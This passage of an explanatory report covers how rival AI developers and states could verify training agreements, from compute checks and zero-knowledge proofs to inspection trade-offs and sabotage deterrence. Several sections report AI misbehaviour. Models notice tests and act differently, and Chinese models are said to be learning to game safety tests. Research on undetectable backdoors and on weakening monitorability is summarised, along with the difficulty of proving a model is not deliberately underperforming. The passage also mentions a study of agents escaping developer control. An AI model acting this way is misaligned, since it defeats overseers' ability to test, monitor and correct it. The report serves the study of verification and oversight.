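Newer training methods that need less communication between chips make verification harder. Large runs used to need thousands of chips in one place, because the chips had to constantly exchange updates to the weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour limiting the connections between small groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send answers to customers but too little to exchange these updates. With the newer methods, many modest sites can work together on one run, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres as a result.

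The other change is the growth of reinforcement learning. Much of the computation in this kind of training goes to having the model attempt problems, which is the same computation as answering a customer. Weight updates still distinguish training from serving customers, but they may be a small share of the computation. A limit on pretraining alone could leave much of a developer's progress unrestricted, while a limit that also covered reinforcement learning would be harder to check.

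### Whether a run was as declared

A developer may disclose a training run but understate its size or leave out some of the data. To check, a verifier needs a *training transcript*, which records the data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can then repeat part of the run and see whether it produces the same weights.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a model. The verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the next few training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two never match exactly and the verifier has to allow some error. Other researchers later found that false transcripts could pass such tests.

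Yonadav Shavit extended the idea to international agreements in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for them. A developer that left a large run out of its declarations could not account for that run's fingerprints.

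Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud added a test of the training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model usually does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. The verifier can therefore test each saved copy of the model on the text that the transcript lists just before it, and look for this brief improvement. If the developer has listed the wrong text, the improvement should be missing. The researchers tried this on language models far smaller than frontier models.

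Repeating part of a run catches large lies more reliably than small ones. Suppose a transcript divides a run into 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 100 of them at random. If 3% of the segments are false, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance is 1%. The method is good enough for checking a limit on the size of training runs, since a forbidden run would take up a lot of chip time. It is much less useful for catching a developer that has added a small amount of data to give its model a hidden behaviour.

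Even a 1% check takes a lot of computing. If the original run used 100,000 chips for 100 days, the verifier would need 1,000 chips for the same period. Both sides would also have to trust the place where those chips were kept, because the transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal.

The verifier would then add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. The two figures may not match even if the developer is honest. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that officially took 10^25 operations might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who didn't allow for this would find a third of the operations unexplained.

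A developer could avoid sharing a transcript by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one kind that shows a particular model produced a particular answer, and another that covers every step of training. Developers can combine the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the whole run. The paper also describes a kind that takes less computation and shows only that a finished model achieves a claimed result on examples chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long the training took.

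Proving a whole training run still takes far too much computation to be practical for frontier models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for language models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations and adding up the results. Its tests cover one passage of 512 tokens, or fragments of text, at a time. Frontier developers process millions of tokens in each step, and the largest open-weight models have about a trillion weights.

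### What the model will do

Even if a verifier could confirm every declared fact about a training run, it still wouldn't know how the model will behave. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince another party.

A trainer can give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the backdoored and honest versions differ. For some simple kinds of network, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training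 data. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The result about testing is more worrying for governments because it applies to every kind of classifier. The result about inspecting the weights covers networks much simpler than modern language models, and nobody has proved that it extends to them. The proofs show that passing every test cannot rule out a backdoor, but they are not evidence that a developer has planted one.

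Checking the training process can prevent some backdoors that checking the finished model cannot detect. The backdoor in the simple networks comes entirely from the random numbers the trainer starts with. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a verifier could prevent it by supplying those numbers or generating them jointly with the trainer. Scher and Thiergart already recommend checking the random starting weights for another reason, to confirm that a run did not continue an earlier, undeclared one. But a trainer can also introduce hidden behaviour through the training data, where a small addition is hard to find.

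Developers also test for tendencies that nobody intended. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often remark that they are being tested and occasionally behave differently as a result. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

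Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them substantially if it was wrong.

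These models were safer in real use than in tests, which might reassure someone worried about models that behave well only under observation. It also means that test results can be wrong in either direction, and that the error depends on what the model takes the test to be about. OpenAI could measure the difference because it has records of how people use its models. A rival would have only the test results unless OpenAI shared those records.

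Developers also use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A rival's promise to monitor its models closely may therefore become less valuable even if the rival keeps it.

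Verifiers could at least make sure that tests are run honestly. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, so that the tester doesn't see the weights and the developer doesn't see the questions. A hash can then show that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart think this technology is close to ready, though perhaps not secure against a determined state. The technology would prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the model will behave the same way outside the test.

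### How soon the tools could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce dozens of such measures. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technical obstacle. A "medium" rating means some invention is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

| Measure | What it would help to show | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
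| Register of chips and their owners | Where the declared chips are | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | Whether chips have moved | High | 2–4 years |
| Recorded signatures of permitted work | Whether chips are doing anything else | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't easily join a large run | High | 1–2 years |
| FlexHEGs | Whether chips follow agreed rules | Medium | 2–5 years |
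| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the run matches its transcript | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Transcripts and models, without leaks | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Better methods of evaluation | How a model is likely to behave | Medium | 1–5 years |

They have low confidence in most of these estimates, and they assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates are best read as what governments could achieve in an emergency, and no such effort has followed. In November 2024, they proposed recording the signatures of permitted work and thought this could be in use within two years. Two years later, Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried it with external sensors, and his own experiment used one chip.

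The last row also differs from the others in a way the table doesn't show: engineers know what a working chip register or location check would look like, but nobody yet knows what test would reliably show how a very capable model will behave. Scher and Thiergart concede that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a model has not deliberately underperformed in a test.

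### What an inspection does to trust

None of these checks is perfect, so a developer has to decide how much a result should change its mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating on an agreement. Suppose also that an inspection would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time but raise a false alarm about an honest one 10% of the time.

Among 1,000 such rivals, 200 would be cheating and 800 would be honest. The inspection would flag 160 of the cheaters and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 80 of the honest rivals and clear the other 720. A rival that passes therefore has about a 5% chance of being a cheater (40 in 760). A rival that is flagged has about a 67% chance (160 in 240), so a third of the flagged rivals are honest.

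What the developer does next depends on its restraint threshold, the confidence in its rival that it needs before it will hold back.

| Confidence needed | No inspection (80% confident) | Clean result (95% confident) | Alarm (33% confident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |
| 50% | Restrain | Restrain | Race |
| 90% | Race | Restrain | Race |
| 97% | Race | Race | Race |

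The inspection is most useful to the developer that needs 90% confidence. That developer would have raced without an inspection, but now holds back if the result is clean, which happens 76% of the time. The result doesn't change what the developers at the two extremes do.

The developer that needs 50% confidence would have held back anyway, so the inspection can change its decision only by leading it to race. The inspection can still be worthwhile. With the payoffs from the earlier assurance game (10 for mutual restraint, 7 for racing alone, 3 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone), always restraining earns 8 points on average, while racing after an alarm and restraining otherwise earns 8.24.

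But this assumes that a wrongly accused rival continues to show restraint. If the rival notices the developer racing and starts racing too, the developer gets 3 points in those cases instead of 7, and its average falls to 7.92, which is worse than if it had ignored the alarm. A developer whose rival can see and respond to its moves should therefore investigate an alarm before doing anything that looks like racing.

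A second inspection helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. After an alarm, a clean second result restores the developer's confidence to 69%, which is enough for the developer that needs 50%. A second alarm lowers it to 6%. Two clean results raise it to almost 99%, which is enough even for the developer that needs 97%. Repeating the same inspection helps much less, because whatever fooled the inspectors the first time may fool them again.

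Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors that measure things like power. The others depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

Suppose each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of catching a cheat. Together they would miss a cheat less than 2% of the time. But if each also had a 10% chance of a false alarm, an honest rival would set off at least one 47% of the time. Acting only when two or more layers raised an alarm would cut false accusations to 11% and still catch 89% of cheats. The parties would benefit from agreeing on such a rule in advance, because after an alarm the accuser and the accused will want different rules.

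The verification layers that depend on people are available now, while the technical ones need more research. But nobody knows how well the ones that depend on people work against a determined state. A large secret training project would need many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Yet the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, had been running for more than 15 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it from the inside.

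### Scale, care and aims

The scale of a rival's training is easier to verify than anything else a developer wants to know about the rival. If the rival allowed inspectors into its known data centres and sensors on its chips, the inspectors and sensors could probably detect a very large undeclared training run there. Engineers would first have to show that these methods work on thousands of chips. Satellite images and chip sales records would limit the size of any data centre the rival could hide. The rival's pace of progress is harder to verify, because a chip count does not reveal better training methods.

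Inspectors could also check many of the precautions a rival takes. They could confirm which tests it ran, how long it spent on them before release, whether it tested the same model it released, and how well it guards the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compliance with testing procedures among the things that can be verified now or soon. Experts would still disagree about whether the tests were good enough.

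No available method can give a rival conclusive assurance about a model's aims. Verifying the data, the random numbers and the training steps would rule out some ways of planting a hidden behaviour, but not tendencies that arise by accident. A developer could therefore get much of the evidence it needs if it mainly fears being outpaced, but not if it mainly fears what its rival's model will do, however many inspectors the rival lets in. The developer can refuse to use the rival's model, but that does not protect it if the model escapes the rival's control.

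## What a developer gives away by letting rivals look

An inspector who can confirm that a training run is harmless can usually also learn how it works, so even a developer that is keeping to a safe pace has a reason to refuse access. Most developers allow far less access than inspectors would need to confirm a safe pace, and a worried rival sees the refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Deep enough to deter, shallow enough to be safe

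*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation for arms races between states, that each side fears the other would secretly break a limit, is incomplete. Arms races are expensive for both sides, and a state with nothing to hide could let the other inspect it. Enough inspectors would detect any cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other.

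They argue that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. Someone checking a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore that information. An agreement therefore needs inspections thorough enough to deter cheating without leaving the inspected side dangerously exposed. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing useful beyond whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

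A simplified numerical example shows how the need to deter cheating can conflict with the need to protect secrets. Let m be the depth of inspection, from 0 to 1, and let it equal the chance of catching a cheat. A developer gains 6 by cheating and loses 10 if caught, so deterring cheating requires 10m to be at least 6, which means m must be at least 0.6. The same inspection leaks secrets worth 8m to the developer, and the agreement is worth 4. The developer will accept only if 8m is at most 4, so m can be at most 0.5. No depth satisfies both conditions, so the developers reach no agreement, even though both want one.

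If the inspectors find a method that leaks half as much, the loss from the leak falls to 4m and any inspection depth from 0.6 to 1 works. The developers should then choose 0.6, because deeper inspection would reduce the agreement's value without deterring anyone further. Other changes can also open a gap between the two limits.

| Change from the original case | Lowest m that deters | Highest m the developer accepts | Agreement possible? |
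|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Leaks cost half as much | 0.6 | 1 | Yes |
| Getting caught costs 15 instead of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The agreement is worth 6 instead of 4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Satellites and informants already catch 30% of cheats | 0.43 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the last row, inspectors need to catch only some of the cheats that outside observers would miss, so better satellites can make an agreement possible without more inspectors.

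### The evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want other countries to discover the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI developer whose next model was going badly would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

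Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was then trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that more intrusive inspections would have prevented the 2003 war if they had been safe for Saddam. That is hard to establish, since the United States was already trying to remove him and might have invaded anyway.

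During the Cold War, American negotiators proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after they settled for more limited inspections. One of their ideas was a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

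These cases are good evidence that the conflict is real and that governments knew about it, but weaker evidence of how often it prevents an agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections could have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. A developer that doesn't want a limit can always say that inspections would expose its secrets.

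### What each disclosure about training reveals

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where the thing to be inspected is kept alongside other secrets. AI training is close to the worst case, because the chips an inspector would want to examine hold the weights, run the training code, and may also handle customers' private data.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked under those conditions before. Those conditions might hold for an isolated government project, but they don't hold for the frontier developers of 2026, which sell access to their models and use the same models to help build the next ones.

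Some disclosures are still much cheaper than others.

| Disclosure | What a rival could check | What else the rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| That a large data centre exists | Rough scale | Almost nothing, since satellites already show it |
| How many chips are inside | Scale | Little, beyond some purchasing plans |
| The share of compute that goes to training | Pace | Business plans, and perhaps when to expect the next model |
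| The compute behind one training run | The size of the run | How efficient the developer's methods are |
| Safety tests and their results | Care | Sometimes, ways to get more out of a model |
| Security arrangements | Care | Where a thief should try first |
| A full training transcript | Nearly everything about the run | The data, the algorithms and the weights |

Even the amount of compute behind a training run can help a rival. If two models get the same test scores and one developer reveals that it used a third of the compute, its rival learns that a method three times as efficient exists and has good reason to look for it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

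Secrets also differ in how long they stay useful to a rival. A chip count goes out of date as the developer buys more chips, but a rival that learns a better training method can keep using it after the agreement collapses. A developer deciding whether to admit inspectors therefore has to consider what rivals could do with the information after the agreement ends. If two developers have promised to slow down, inspections could even speed up the race by letting the one that is behind learn how to train more efficiently.

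### The redactions in METR's assessment

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

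Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their own work. METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz points out that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep speeding up.

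The redactions make commercial sense, but Brinsa relays an Associated Press report that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check. A company with something embarrassing to hide could also cite commercial reasons, and a rival reading the report can't tell the difference, so it has to rely on METR's judgement.

Even so, a trusted examiner can add a good deal that outsiders could not learn from a public report. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that in the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the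 models of that time was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The conflict is milder for some questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how a company's agents behave is less useful to competitors than evidence about how it speeds up research. Disclosing a developer's pace of research may therefore help rivals more than disclosing how careful it is, even though pace may be easier to measure.

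### Whether more information always helps

Disclosure can leak a developer's secrets. Revealing its progress can also be dangerous in itself, because a rival may learn that it could win the race by cutting corners.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between AI developers. Each developer has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works safely with a probability equal to the developer's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, so e measures its hostility to the rival.

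Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing developer can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore avoid being overtaken only if s is at most Δ/e, which is very small when the lead is narrow.

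The table gives the formulas for two developers under three assumptions about what they know, followed by the chance of disaster in three examples. In the formulas, c is the winner's own capability, and safety cannot exceed 1.

| | Neither knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the winner | μ/(2e) | c/(1 + e) | Δ/e |
| Risk if μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
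| Risk if μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Risk if μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. The first example fits this well, but in the last, two developers are safer if they show each other their capabilities than if each knows only its own. They are less hostile to each other than in the first example, so a developer that can see it is behind is more willing to let a careful leader win.

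In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) examined when the result holds. In their model, a small advantage improves a developer's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that revealing capabilities lets developers take fewer risks if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to take more if they turn out to be close. The increase in danger often outweighs the decrease.

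The example with μ = 4 shows both effects. About 56% of the time, the leader finds itself far enough ahead to be completely safe. The other 44% of the time, the race is close and the average risk of disaster is 52%. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on how close the race turns out to be. Public test scores suggest that the race among the leading American developers is very close.

Both models concern how far along each developer is. They don't cover evidence that a rival is keeping a promise of restraint, which a developer in an assurance game needs. Developers would therefore benefit from revealing whether they are within an agreed limit, but as little as possible about how far ahead or behind they are. METR's assessment did nearly the reverse, since it had no agreed limit to check and published an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which might alarm a rival.

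### Ways to reveal less

Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether a state has complied. For AI, this could be a data centre that both sides trust. A developer would bring in its training transcript, and the centre would repeat parts of the run and release only an agreed answer, such as whether the run stayed below a limit.

Both sides would have to inspect the building, chips and software before any secrets arrived, and neither could be allowed to remove equipment afterwards. The host government could still seize the data centre, and a spy could abuse access to it, as the CIA did with inspections in Iraq. An ordinary inspection leaks a little every time. A trusted data centre should leak nothing unless its security fails, in which case it leaks everything. If a full transcript is worth 100 to its owner, in the units of the earlier example, a 5% chance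 of a breach is an expected loss of 5, which is more than the 4 that the agreement is worth.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted building. Like the missile sensor, they let a rival check one fact without revealing anything else. Proving a whole frontier training run is still impractical, but proofs about a finished model's answers are closer to being practical. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system called FlashProve, which proves which model produced a given response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. One use might be to confirm that chips declared to be serving customers were doing so.

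Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving inference adds an overhead of 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. A verifier could reduce this burden by demanding proofs for a random sample of answers after the developer had committed to all of them. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 10% to the total computation. But the proofs would not cover how the developer trained the model, or any undeclared work. They also require precise statements, such as "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations", so they could not establish that "this company took reasonable care".

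Developers could also make each disclosure depend on the other's. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023) model players who act through computer programs that can read each other. A program can be written to reveal its private information only if the other program will reveal its own and then act in an agreed way. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such players can do as well without a mediator as if they had never had secrets, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both.

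The condition on later behaviour matters because a simple swap protects a developer from being the only one to disclose, but not from a rival that uses the information to race. Computer programs can rule that out in advance because each can read what the other will do, but a company's board can't show a competitor how it will decide next year. Companies would also need a way to check that the disclosed records were genuine.

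Both developers could deposit records with a neutral party, which would release them only when both sets were complete. They could start with chip counts and move on to more sensitive figures, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. This works well for information that can be shared in small pieces, but poorly for a training algorithm, because the first useful description may reveal most of it. It also works better between equals, because a developer with a large technical lead would reveal far more than it learned.

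Another option is to limit something that outsiders can already see, as the naval treaties did. A cap on the total power of a developer's data centres would need fewer intrusive checks than a limit on training runs, but it would also restrict the chips that serve customers. Coe and Vaynman discuss an equivalent from the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been fairly easy to monitor but very disruptive.

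### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals can also work together on safety without opening their training runs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four dangers of such work: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

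Bucknall and colleagues judge two areas the easiest to share. One is research on verification. A method for proving how much compute a run used doesn't make the run more effective. The main worries are that designing the method may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips, and that one side might build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. The other area is shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents. These mostly consist of what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little, though governments sometimes shape international standards to suit their own industries.

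Infrastructure and evaluation methods are harder to share safely. A joint computing cluster for safety research could also train dangerous models. Testing what a model can do at its best requires techniques for drawing out its abilities, and those techniques can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased content are much safer to share than tests for skill at cyberattacks, so the four broad areas are only a rough guide to what is safe to share.

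The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. There is a precedent for this kind of sharing, however. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

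## When suspicion leads to sabotage

Two states can share safety research and still suspect each other of being close to building an AI system that would give its owner decisive power. Either may then try to disable the other's project before it succeeds, and regard the attack as defence.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can happen even when neither side wants to fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But a state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself not to demand a better settlement later. Its rival may therefore choose to fight while it still can, even if the rising state has no hostile plans.

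### When striking first pays

Let s be the chance that an attack would stop the rival's project, and p the chance that the project would otherwise give the rival a decisive edge. Let L be the attacker's loss if that happened, and C the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when

s × p × L > C.

If s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 10, a state expects to gain from an attack once p exceeds 0.2. A state that puts p at 0.3 expects an attack to reduce its losses by 15, which is more than C. If good evidence about the rival's training lowered its estimate of p to 0.1, the expected reduction would be only 5, so the state would no longer have this motive to attack.

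Cheap attacks need much less suspicion than expensive ones. The figures below are invented, with L still at 100.

| Action | Chance of success | Cost | Suspicion above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 0.2 | 1 | 5% |
| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 10 | 20% |
| Military strike | 0.8 | 60 | 75% |

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that retaliatory threats do little to deter a state that expects its attack to stay secret, although attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's own AI projects may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might happily accept an exchange in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen".

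In the same volume, Fearon argues that the loss is smaller than many people fear. He expects that even a state with AGI could neither reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike nor build a perfect defence against them, so it could not safely invade. If L were 20 instead of 100, the open cyberattack in the table would never be worthwhile, however strong the suspicion. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and they may expect a larger loss than Fearon does.

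The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, but a state that can wait for better information often should. At a suspicion of 30%, an immediate cyberattack is worth 5 on balance. If the state could first learn for certain whether the project was dangerous, it would attack only in the 30% of cases when it was, gaining 40 each time, so waiting would be worth 12. Attacking immediately becomes the better choice if delay would cut the attack's chance of success below about 27%. A state that fears a sudden breakthrough, or expects its rival to move the project somewhere safer, therefore has reason to act on weaker evidence.

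Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) models a state whose rival may be arming. If the state can see the rival arming, the threat of a preventive war is enough to stop it. If the state can't see, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret, and the state may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

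### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has less reason to try.

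The argument starts from two dangers that Katzke and Futerman also stress: the sole owner of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system. The rivals would not believe a promise to use it peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states can already sabotage a rival's project. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most labs is lax.

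States would respond in stages, starting with espionage and covert interference, moving on to open cyberattacks, and keeping physical attacks as a last resort. The early stages would partly serve to warn that worse may follow. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks. Their suggestions include discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, placing data centres far from cities, and not protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal version of this arrangement needs no new treaty. A state would hold back because it feared sabotage, whether or not it trusted its rivals.

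Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence and the attempt to dominate is the coercive act. Self-defence is a reasonable description when a state is resisting a real bid for dominance, but the saboteur has to decide for itself whether a project is such a bid. If it is wrong, it has attacked a rival that was no threat.

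### How likely such attacks are

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible saboteur. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war.

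Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay is at least 42% on these figures. The 17-point difference comes from cases in which China attacks effectively and the United States doesn't back down, and in those cases sabotage could turn into a war.

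Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might also be content to let the Americans go first, follow closely, and put the technology to better use. In that case they would want to steal from American projects, not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state like Russia, with a weak AI programme, might be more tempted by war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that AGI would help its owner attack, which would raise s and perhaps lower C. If they are right, the lagging state has as much reason to fear sabotage as the leader does, and MAIM overlooks the more likely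 attack by focusing on stopping the front-runner.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic, modeling the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but each sabotages the other. That result follows from the choice of game, so the results from changing the model are more informative. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike made the rivalry less stable each time, even though repeated play often helps players cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

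### Whether the threat would stop anyone

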